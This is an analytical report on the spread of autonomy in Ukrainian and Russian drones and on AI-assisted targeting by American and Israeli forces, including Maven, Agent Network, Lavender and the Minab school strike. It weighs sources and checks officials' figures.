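### What the drones do for themselves

Long-range drones need to navigate without satellites because both armies jam the signals. Dignitas Ukraine's *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?* explains that jamming can push a drone off course even when it is flying itself. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites. The systems run on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. At that price either army could fit them to thousands of drones, though it isn't clear how many have them.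 CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* lists navigation assistance among the AI functions already present in Ukraine.

The evidence is best for drones that guide themselves over the last stretch of a flight. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), published on 29 October, a reporter watched a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, test its Lupynis drone outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units already use this model.

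AI-guided drones have spread quickly. In June 2025, Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described AI drones as something both armies were still racing to develop. Her employer, the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, found that neither side was using them at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, reported around the same time that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't reliably hit moving targets. By July 2026, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) was describing attacks by AI-guided Hornet drones on Russian supply lines.

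Russia's progress is harder to date. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian account, says AI modules for recognition and final guidance came into widespread use in Russian drones by about 2024. That conflicts with the Institute's finding of June 2025. The later date seems safer, because a few recovered modules could easily suggest that every drone had one.

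Target recognition is in use at the front too. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and draw a square around it when the pilot may not see it at all. The Fourth Law trains its software on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The error rates of such programs are much less clear. Telling civilians from soldiers is far harder than recognising a tank, particularly when a civilian's coat is green like a uniform. *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026), a Sunday Times article, states that Russian targeting software can make this distinction, but gives no test result.

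Swarms are still experimental. Petraeus told The Sunday Times that both sides are experimenting with autonomous systems. Hauschild also quotes a 2025 CSIS assessment that swarming was at the stage of "small-scale experiments", and a Ukrainian defence source who said that large AI swarms weren't yet achievable. A mass attack can succeed even if the drones don't communicate with each other as a swarm would. If a city's defenders can shoot down nine drones in a minute, they stop 90 per cent of an attack by ten drones arriving in that minute, but only 30 per cent of an attack by 30.

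The boldest claim that drones have selected and attacked targets on their own comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, in which ten drones in "Terminator mode" reportedly cut their communication links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The claim became public in June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Hauschild reports the test as fact but appears to be describing the same claim, so his article isn't a second source. Even if the story is true, one trial of ten drones doesn't mean that Ukraine uses such weapons routinely.

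Officially, Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with dozens of units using the Lupynis. The ban may cover the decision to attack but not the steering, or units may be ignoring it.

The evidence about Russia is better because Ukrainians can examine the drones they bring down. Frontliner reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects targets independently. Military experts told Hauschild that drones found in Zaporizhzhia flew to a set location and could then choose the exact target. CSIS calls Russia the closest to full autonomy but says no one has achieved it. By its strict standard, the machine would have to plan its own route, find the target and decide how to strike it.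 A drone that picks a lorry to hit after people send it to a town doesn't meet this standard, but it is still an autonomous weapon system.

Russia therefore probably uses a few autonomous weapon systems now. But investigators can't tell from a wreck whether a drone used its autonomous capabilities on its last flight. The first Shahed attack drone confirmed to have carried an AI module in combat, in June 2025, also had a radio control system, so a person could have chosen its target.

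### A shared map, with people making the decisions

Ukraine's closest equivalent to the command network Petraeus forecasts is Delta, a battle-management platform. An engineer familiar with Delta compared it to "military Google maps" in CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn...* (2026). Units that find targets and units that attack them can share its digital map of positions, targets and other information. Petraeus said in April that the Ukrainians' "real genius" was how they pull everything together. He had watched surveillance drones take turns following one Russian soldier until attack drones went after him.

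Delta handles the early steps of a command network, gathering reports and combining them into one picture, and people do most of the rest. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in March 2025 that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack, and in October 2026 the head of The Fourth Law's test team still insisted that people select the targets. Outside the exceptional cases above, a commander or pilot decides on each strike, informed by Delta.

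Software could in theory take over the assignment of weapons fairly easily, but the drones would have to be able to carry out its commands. In the 2025 interview *“Software-Defined Warfare” Has Arrived*, MacAlpine told Petraeus that each Ukrainian brigade seemed to be engineering its own solutions. Petraeus answered that commanders have to share such ideas and get them into doctrine and training. A network covering several brigades would also have to work with all their different drones and radios.

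The middle reading of the forecast requires far fewer operators than machines, but automated guidance in the last stretch of a flight barely reduces the number of operators needed. Petraeus says pilots now sit at a joystick for 30 to 60 minutes at a time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, or 1 per cent of a half-hour flight. Automating the rest of the flight would save much more of the pilot's time. If software flew the first 29 minutes and a pilot took over only to choose the target, one pilot could in principle handle 30 drones that arrived a minute apart.

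The map also shows less of the battlefield than it appears to. CBS News credits Ukraine with "nearly absolute" surveillance and strike capabilities within roughly 30 kilometres of the front. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, rejects the idea of a transparent battlefield in ChinaTalk's *War*, a 2025 podcast interview, pointing out that Russian troops had just pushed 20 kilometres through the Ukrainian line north of Pokrovsk. Ryan served in Afghanistan, which he calls the most densely watched battlefield in history before Ukraine, and says the enemy regularly surprised his side there too. A network that assigned weapons using such an incomplete picture would do very well against the targets it detected, but might make its commander too confident that there were no others.

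Ryan does value these platforms for updating maps automatically, showing the range of each unit's weapons, and letting tired staff officers wargame many options quickly. These uses are an early form of what the weak reading of the forecast predicts. Russia may be further along in using AI to plan attacks. Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* reports that a senior Ukrainian air-defence commander told Reuters he was concerned by Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could make planning each strike much faster. He was describing an enemy's planning from the outside, so his claim needs support from captured software or prisoners.

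### What jamming does to a network

Jamming gives an army a reason to automate each drone, but it also cuts off the data that a central network needs. If a Lupynis drone loses its radio link in the last 500 metres, it can still hit its target vehicle. But headquarters gets no video of the result, so it may send another drone after a vehicle that is already destroyed, or leave alone one that still works.

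Jamming also disrupts surveillance, because AI can fly a drone through it but can't send the drone's pictures back. Suppose a drone reports a lorry moving at 40 kilometres an hour and then loses contact. After one minute the lorry could be anywhere within about 670 metres, an area of 1.4 square kilometres. After three minutes the area is 12.6 square kilometres, nine times as large. Roads and rivers narrow the search, but central command's picture of the battlefield still goes out of date quickly.

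Fibre-optic drones, by contrast, keep sending video to the operator and the network through their cable. But CBS News notes that the cable restricts the drone's range and is in limited supply. An army that relied on cables would keep its human pilots and its data, and would need autonomy less.

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Daniels (2026) argues that American forces should plan for bad connections as the normal condition. He expects jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons to leave most future operations with poor communications or none. AI could let a machine keep tracking its target after losing contact with its operator, and AI decision-support software could help soldiers make sense of incomplete information.

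The second of these is close to what an AI staff officer would do, and it is risky because software can fill a gap in the reports with a plausible guess, which looks exactly like a sighting on a map unless the designers mark it. Daniels warns that the technology is advancing faster than the testing, training and lines of authority that would let troops trust it at the front. He wants testers to expose AI to battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, and military education to replace reflexive doubt about AI with well-founded confidence.

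Daniels draws on the experience of John Deere and Tesla in winning users' trust. The comparison is limited because military systems, unlike tractors, face enemies who try to blind their sensors. The report's funders include the defence contractor Leidos and the AI company Primer AI, though the Atlantic Council says it keeps control of its conclusions. The warning about connections is still believable because the fighting in Ukraine supports it.

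If Daniels is right, the first networks will probably be small or stationary. A group of drones flying close together can use short radio links, and the radars and guns around a city can use buried cables. Both would fit Petraeus's air-defence example. A single network directing weapons along hundreds of kilometres of front would be much more fragile.

### Checking Petraeus's figures

Petraeus bases his public case partly on three numbers. According to the summary of his September podcast, RUSI's *The Future of War*, unmanned systems cause nearly 90 per cent of Russia's killed and wounded on the front line, and Ukraine produces around eight million drones a year. He also told The Sunday Times that 90 per cent of drones can currently be taken down.

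Petraeus's figure for the drones' share of battlefield casualties is higher than an independent estimate from a year earlier. In October 2025, War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, put the share at roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Hauschild reports an estimate of about 45,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded each month. Artillery and all other causes would account for about 4,500 of them by Petraeus's figure and between 9,000 and 13,500 by War Room's.

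Both could be right, because drones may have taken a larger share since 2025 and War Room's figure isn't limited to Russian losses. The counts may also overstate drones' share, since drones film their own hits and shells don't. Still, drones have clearly become the deadliest weapon of the war, as *Engines of war* (2025), an article in The Economist, concluded from studies by RUSI and CSIS. But people were flying most of them. Petraeus told the House of Lords that remotely piloted systems inflict the "overwhelming majority" of Russian casualties. The 90 per cent figure is therefore evidence that drones matter, but only indirect evidence about autonomy.

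An annual rate of eight million drones is plausible for 2026 but not for "every year". Lightsource's *The front line is a factory floor*, a company blog post about one of Petraeus's talks, gives roughly two million for 2024. Petraeus's own figures were about 3.5 million for 2025 and a projected seven million for 2026. The post adds that Kyiv's published numbers are a little lower. One manufacturer told Petraeus that it alone would make three million in 2026, so some of his information comes from companies describing their own plans.

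The figure for drones stopped is the hardest to check. In Hauschild's account, Petraeus doesn't say which drones he means or where the number comes from. It is also hard to reconcile with his other two figures. If drones cause 90 per cent of 45,000 casualties a month, they cause about 486,000 a year. If half of eight million drones are one-way attack drones and a tenth of those get through, they make 400,000 hits, many of them on vehicles and buildings. Reusable bombers would add casualties, but the total would still struggle to reach 486,000. He may have meant long-range drones attacking cities, which defenders can see coming for an hour.

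Autonomy would defeat only some of the defences against drones. Arab News' *From AI to Starlink* describes jammers, interceptor drones, nets over roads and machine guns, and the last three also work against a drone that flies itself. In a hypothetical case, jamming stops 60 of every 100 drones, other defences stop 30 and ten get through. If jamming stopped working and the other defences still caught three-quarters of the drones that reached them, 25 would get through. That would be a serious change for the defender, who would nevertheless still stop most of the drones.

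### Autonomy by the end of 2026

Petraeus expected the use of autonomous systems in Ukraine to increase by the end of 2026. Reports from the last three months of the year support his forecast. NPR's account of the Lupynis appeared in October. In November, *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Kronen Zeitung, described both sides using masses of drones that increasingly fly with the help of AI. According to Kryzhanivska, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system.

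She also cites Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city as a test range, calibrating its cameras and then studying residents' videos to assess the damage. Daylight would suit drones that steer by camera. Daylight attacks would also frighten more people, which he accepts as another motive. His explanation is reasonable, but he infers it from Russian behaviour, not from Russian documents.

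The prediction of "increasing use" was easy to meet because autonomy was already spreading at the start of 2026. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, said in January that some drones were completing the final seconds of an attack on their own. The late-2026 reports give no totals showing how fast use grew that year. More importantly for the 2030 forecast, they describe better individual drones, not a network that assigns tasks to groups of them.

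In April Petraeus made a more demanding forecast, telling CBS News that fully autonomous systems, with people defining the missions and machines carrying them out, would be possible "within a couple of years", perhaps in Ukraine first. Some Ukrainians expect the change even sooner. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the country's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be partly or fully out of decisions about attacking targets, Euromaidan Press reports. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has similarly warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions in 2027, NPR reports. Both men have good information, and both have a strong reason to alarm their allies. If pilots are still choosing most targets at the end of 2027, that will count against the Ukrainians' timetables, but not yet against Petraeus's.

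### Drones and older ways of fighting

Autonomy also matters more if drones can do more of the fighting. In the Defense One documentary *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, Tucker (2026) presents the spring and summer of 2026 as a turning point. In his account, Ukraine combined air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to recapture territory with fewer people at risk. Petraeus concludes from such successes that Western armies should replace their armoured battalions with drone battalions, as he told CBS News.

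Ryan disagrees and calls war "additive", meaning that each new technology is used alongside older ones rather than replacing them. He argues that someone still has to take and hold ground, and says any Ukrainian soldier will confirm that drones alone aren't enough. He said this in 2025, before the gains that Tucker describes, and robots that capture positions would weaken his argument.

A newer assessment supports him, however. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst attributes part of Ukraine's better results in 2026 to improved use of drones, but much more to combining drones with infantry, artillery and other tools. The Air Current, an aviation news site, similarly finds that most of the war's core drone innovations were in how people used the machines. For example, the DJI Mavic, one of the war's most effective drones, had been used to film weddings for six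 years before the invasion.

If the RUSI analyst is right, the network in Petraeus's forecast may be more valuable than the autonomy. Software that relays a drone's observations to a gun crew helps combine different arms even if a person approves every shot. But to be useful, the network would have to work with infantry and artillery crews, who get tired, misunderstand messages and sometimes refuse orders. A network of drones alone would be easier to build but would leave out much of the battle.

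### What one war can show

Observers in Ukraine can establish that a drone works in combat, for example by seeing it hit a moving lorry despite jamming. They can't easily establish how often it works, because armies and companies publicise hits but not failures. NPR's reporter saw one successful run, at a site the company had chosen, with an employee driving the target.

Vendors' numbers need particular care. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that an advantage of this kind can make a force "10,000 times more effective". If at least one in ten ordinary drones hits its target, perfect guidance could make each drone at most ten times as effective. He may also have been counting savings in pilots and much later technology, but no figure that large applies to the drone in the field outside Kyiv.

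Governments have their own reasons to influence what is reported. Ukraine wants allies to see it as a leader in drones, and it also supports keeping people involved in decisions to use force, so it has little to gain from confirming that its machines killed on their own. Ukraine's battlefield data could settle some of these questions. It shares this data through a project called Brave1 Dataroom with allied countries that want to train their software. They could also use the data to measure how often recognition programs mistake one thing for another, which would be more useful to a foreign army than another video of a strike.

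Other wars would still differ from this one. "If you study Ukraine, you understand the Ukraine war and nothing else," Ryan told ChinaTalk. He would adjust any lesson for Taiwan to account for distance, terrain, weather, and the enemy's politics and abilities. Ukraine has seen no large-scale air war and no full naval war. Its armies have fought over much the same fields for years, long enough to photograph the same types of vehicle in every season and train their software on the pictures. A force landing on a jungle coast would have no such collection, and small drones launched from the far side of a strait might run out of battery before they got close enough to use their guidance software.

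## AI in American and Israeli targeting

Software steers many of the drones in Ukraine, but people there still match most weapons to targets. American forces have used software for the matching. In the 2026 war with Iran, it combined intelligence, marked possible targets and suggested weapons for them, and officers approved the strikes. The weapons themselves could be conventional, such as Tomahawk cruise missiles. Israel had already used software to recommend targets in Gaza. These two wars provide the best available evidence of what human approval means when software supplies many of the options.

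### What Maven does

The main American system, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system is used to find and strike targets. Image-recognition programs search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A map combines these detections with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. When an officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, comparing their distance, fuel and time to arrive. The officer orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through a sensor.

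Maven is a decision-support system, but it covers nearly the whole kill chain. As CSIS describes it, a person still orders each strike and the software doesn't run groups of machines, so Maven alone doesn't fulfil the middle reading of the forecast. It does give the United States much of the command software an AI network would need to direct weapons.

A second layer of language models lets officers question the system in plain English. A former technology chief of the programme says the models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work at the start of the Iran war. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to its rivals.

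Maven's most impressive result comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A hundredfold reduction in staff would transform a headquarters, and it supports the weak reading. But an exercise is easier than an invasion, and the count of 20 probably leaves out the people elsewhere who trained the software and prepared its data.

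Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the gathering time, an analyst would have more than five hours to study the evidence. Or the headquarters could keep the analysis short and process many more targets. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it cites no test of this. The effect on rigour depends on how commanders use the time they save.

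Early versions of Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, adds that accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain. These figures are at least two years old, so they are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy, but they show that the military put the system into use while it was much less accurate than its analysts.

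### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which builds partly on Palantir's work and is closer to Petraeus's idea of AI staff officers. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense). The network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

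The announcement doesn't define "option", which could mean a target, a weapon or a whole course of action. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the uses. If an agent examines 40 developments overnight and shows the commander three, it has decided to leave out the other 37. The commander can reject any of the three but can't choose a better one that the agent left out. Even if the Pentagon's assurance is accurate, the software can still have much of the influence that a chief of staff has now.

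The war with Iran provides little evidence about Agent Network, which launched four months after the war began. The launch announcement also names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, but not Central Command. The Pentagon has given firmer figures for Maven, which had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to an official in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that all the combatant commands use it and that it is spreading to logistics and budgeting. These figures show that AI tools are reaching headquarters quickly, but not how many users have handed a staff job to an agent, which is what the weak reading requires.

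Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports two doubts about the agents. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so some tasks are too complex for it to do reliably. This limit matters less for an agent that can use an ordinary program for hard calculations. An unnamed defence intelligence official welcomed the agents but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. That is a serious problem for Petraeus's forecast, in which agents would multiply at every headquarters.

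### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. They had struck more than 5,500 by 11 March, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about 460 a day over the first 12 days and 290 a day over the rest. Faster target-finding software can't sustain that rate of strikes once the obvious targets are gone. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target".

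Officials have confirmed that AI was important in the campaign, but not exactly what it did. Stanley said Maven helped American forces strike the 13,000 targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder, a technology news site, credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the officials' statements don't establish that. If analysts had listed a missile site years earlier and an officer used Maven only to assign a weapon to it, the site would still count as a target struck with Maven's help.

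Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command has given the firmest assurances about human control. In a March video, covered by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he promised that people would always decide what to shoot, what not to shoot, and when to shoot. He added that AI could cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. In April he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop", according to NewKerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). In May he wrote in a memo to his commanders that obeying the law of war was "not a constraint on our lethality", as reported in Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

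Cooper's statements are good evidence that the strong reading has not yet come true, because he ran the campaign and would risk a lot by lying about it. He says who makes the decision, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to decide. He also can't promise that this will "always" be the policy, since a later commander or defence secretary could change it before 2030.

Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Stanley himself said the military was good at using AI tactically but not yet at using it to connect supplies to a war that lasts for months. The title is wrong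 that AI betrayed the war, as O'Connor's sources said the systems largely did what their designers intended.

### Officers who urged caution

Some officers who use these tools urge caution. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reproduces a May 2026 Associated Press report on remarks at a special forces conference in Florida. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said troops had to be "very careful" about letting AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said people would first need confidence that it would direct violence only where they intended.

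Bradley's position is closer to Petraeus's than the headline suggests. He accepts the direction of the forecast but gives no date, and he makes it depend on evidence that doesn't yet exist. His colleagues described a more limited role for AI. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the command's senior enlisted leader, wanted AI to take over administrative tasks so troops could concentrate on their missions. Melissa Johnson, who runs the command's purchasing, said AI should enhance an operator's judgement, not replace it.

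The same report contains one of the clearest examples of AI doing a staff officer's job in a war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators. This tedious, careful work fits the weak reading well. A mistake could expose a source, but it wouldn't by itself launch a missile.

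### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel used AI targeting on a large scale before the United States did. Its military used one system, the Gospel, to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza and another, Lavender, to list people it linked to Hamas and other armed groups. According to Airwars, Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people. One intelligence officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, got through dozens a day and contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

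The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the Lavender targeting system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, drawing on accounts from six intelligence officers. They told him that a check of several hundred of the system's selections had found about 90 per cent to be correct. They also said the 20 seconds spent reviewing each target went mainly on confirming that the target was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking that they were men would have removed hardly any of them.

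The Israeli military replied that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about whether to call the software AI, but that matters less to the people on the list than whether anyone reviewed the evidence. Both accounts of the reviews could be accurate if some officers under pressure skipped examinations that the rules required.

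The central figures still come from anonymous officers, and outsiders can't inspect the sample behind the 90 per cent figure. Airwars noted in March 2026 that Israel had never officially accepted killing civilians in strikes that used these tools. The officers' account is credible because several described their own conduct in unflattering terms, but it doesn't show that every unit worked the same way.

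Five people told The Washington Post that the American and Israeli militaries both use Maven (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Strikes that killed civilians

In 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

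If that account is right, Maven contributed directly, because nobody would have attacked a vehicle they hadn't noticed. But Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person judged it to be a threat. A test of Maven's accuracy would have counted the detection as a success.

Shabibi also finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. In the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, he argues that there is no evidence the system made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who promise that AI will save civilians, but it doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. Special forces in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare, an American site on national security law. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

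The worst case came on the first morning of the Iran war, when at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but had stopped being part of the base more than ten years earlier.

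Several accounts attribute the strike to old information. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. An analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people who prepared the target didn't know. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst's note was missed because the military's systems didn't communicate. A former official at the Pentagon's civilian-protection office said staff cuts had stopped its work updating the lists of places that forces must not strike.

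The role of AI in the deadly strike on an Iranian school is disputed. In March, former officials blamed people, not AI, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises the findings but omits the other three causes from its headline.

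These accounts are compatible. People created the outdated record, and the military may then have trusted software to do checks that analysts used to spend hours on. No account here shows that an AI mistook the school for a barracks or selected it without human involvement. The software may even have given the right advice. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If so, the danger at Minab was people ignoring software that slowed them down, rather than automation bias.

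Better AI might also have prevented the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and software is well suited to comparing old pictures with new ones. An agent that did this for every target on the list would be very useful, as long as its warnings could stop a strike until somebody had answered them.

### How much a person can check

Figures from these cases give a rough idea of how much time people had for each decision. Airwars cites a former head of the agency that ran Maven's image recognition as saying that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". The table assumes that 20 people, the size of the cell in the Army exercises, shared those decisions equally.

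| Case | Reported pace | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| One Israeli officer using Lavender | dozens a day | 20 seconds |
| Maven, with 20 people sharing the work | 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds of one person's time |
| Iran, first 24 hours | more than 1,000 targets | one target every 86 seconds across the whole force |
| Iran, 38 days | 13,000 targets | one target every 4.2 minutes across the whole force |

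The Iranian rows measure how often American forces struck a target, not how long anyone spent approving it. Many people can review targets at the same time, and planners could have examined the first day's targets weeks in advance. If each of the first 1,000 targets needed ten minutes each from an analyst, a lawyer and a senior officer, the reviews would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A wartime command can provide that many, so the pace in Iran doesn't prove that approval was a formality. A cell of 20 would have less than ten minutes in total for each target in the same shift, so the smaller staffs that AI makes possible could weaken the checks on AI.

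At 20 seconds each, the Israeli officer's 60 targets would take 20 minutes to review. Over an eight-hour shift, he could have given each one eight minutes. He may have had other duties, but the machine's speed alone doesn't explain such short reviews, and his commanders had apparently decided that 20 seconds was enough.

More time for review wouldn't necessarily have saved the school in Minab. As Semafor points out, reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare new satellite pictures with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An officer could have studied the record for an hour and still approved the strike in good faith. Requiring approval for a recommended strike protects civilians only if the reviewer has the authority to reject it and information that the recommendation wasn't based on, such as a photograph taken that morning.

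Judgements made before a battle can rest on wrong information, which is a problem for a popular way to reconcile human control with speed. A guest commentary for RUSI argues that people should exercise their judgement before a battle, with full information and no time pressure, rather than during a fight at machine speed. Petraeus and Flanagan's preset limits follow the same logic. This is sensible for air defence, where the rules change slowly. But the Minab target was also of a kind that people can judge in advance, and the information about it had been wrong for years. Early judgements need an expiry date, and a network that relied on them would have to be prevented from firing after that date.

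### What outsiders can't find out

The American military doesn't always record what the software did. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake. The strike was one of a series on more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that AI had helped to find them. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

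The military admits al-Rawi's death but not AI's part in it, so Airwars goes too far in calling al-Rawi apparently the first civilian whom any military has admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike. The spokesperson's second answer is more troubling than a yes or a no would have been, because a force that can't tell which strikes used AI can't compare their error rate with that of other strikes. Its commanders therefore lack the evidence that Bradley says they need.

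Keeping such a record should be possible. The agency that ran Maven's image recognition already puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI, according to Airwars. A similar label could stay with each target through the kill chain and list the software's confidence score, the age of the newest picture and how long the reviewer spent on the target.

Secrecy also skews which cases become public. Officials announce totals such as 13,000 targets, while journalists find the mistakes that kill many people in places where someone can count the dead. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 were wrong, 130 strikes would have been mistaken, and most of them might have hit empty buildings and never made the news. Claims of success are also uncertain, because a count of targets struck doesn't show how many were correctly identified.

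The Pentagon hasn't made it easy to learn from the largest known error, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July 2026 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them when Bloomberg described the review in September. By contrast, the military accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

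## Laws and policies on human control of weapons

No American rule forbids the command network that Petraeus describes. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review most weapons that choose their own targets, but it exempts many defensive ones and allows a waiver in an emergency. International law doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each strike, although some of its conditions are hard to meet without one. In the United States, at least, the law is less likely to keep the forecast from coming true than jamming or unreliable software.

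### What Directive 3000.09 allows

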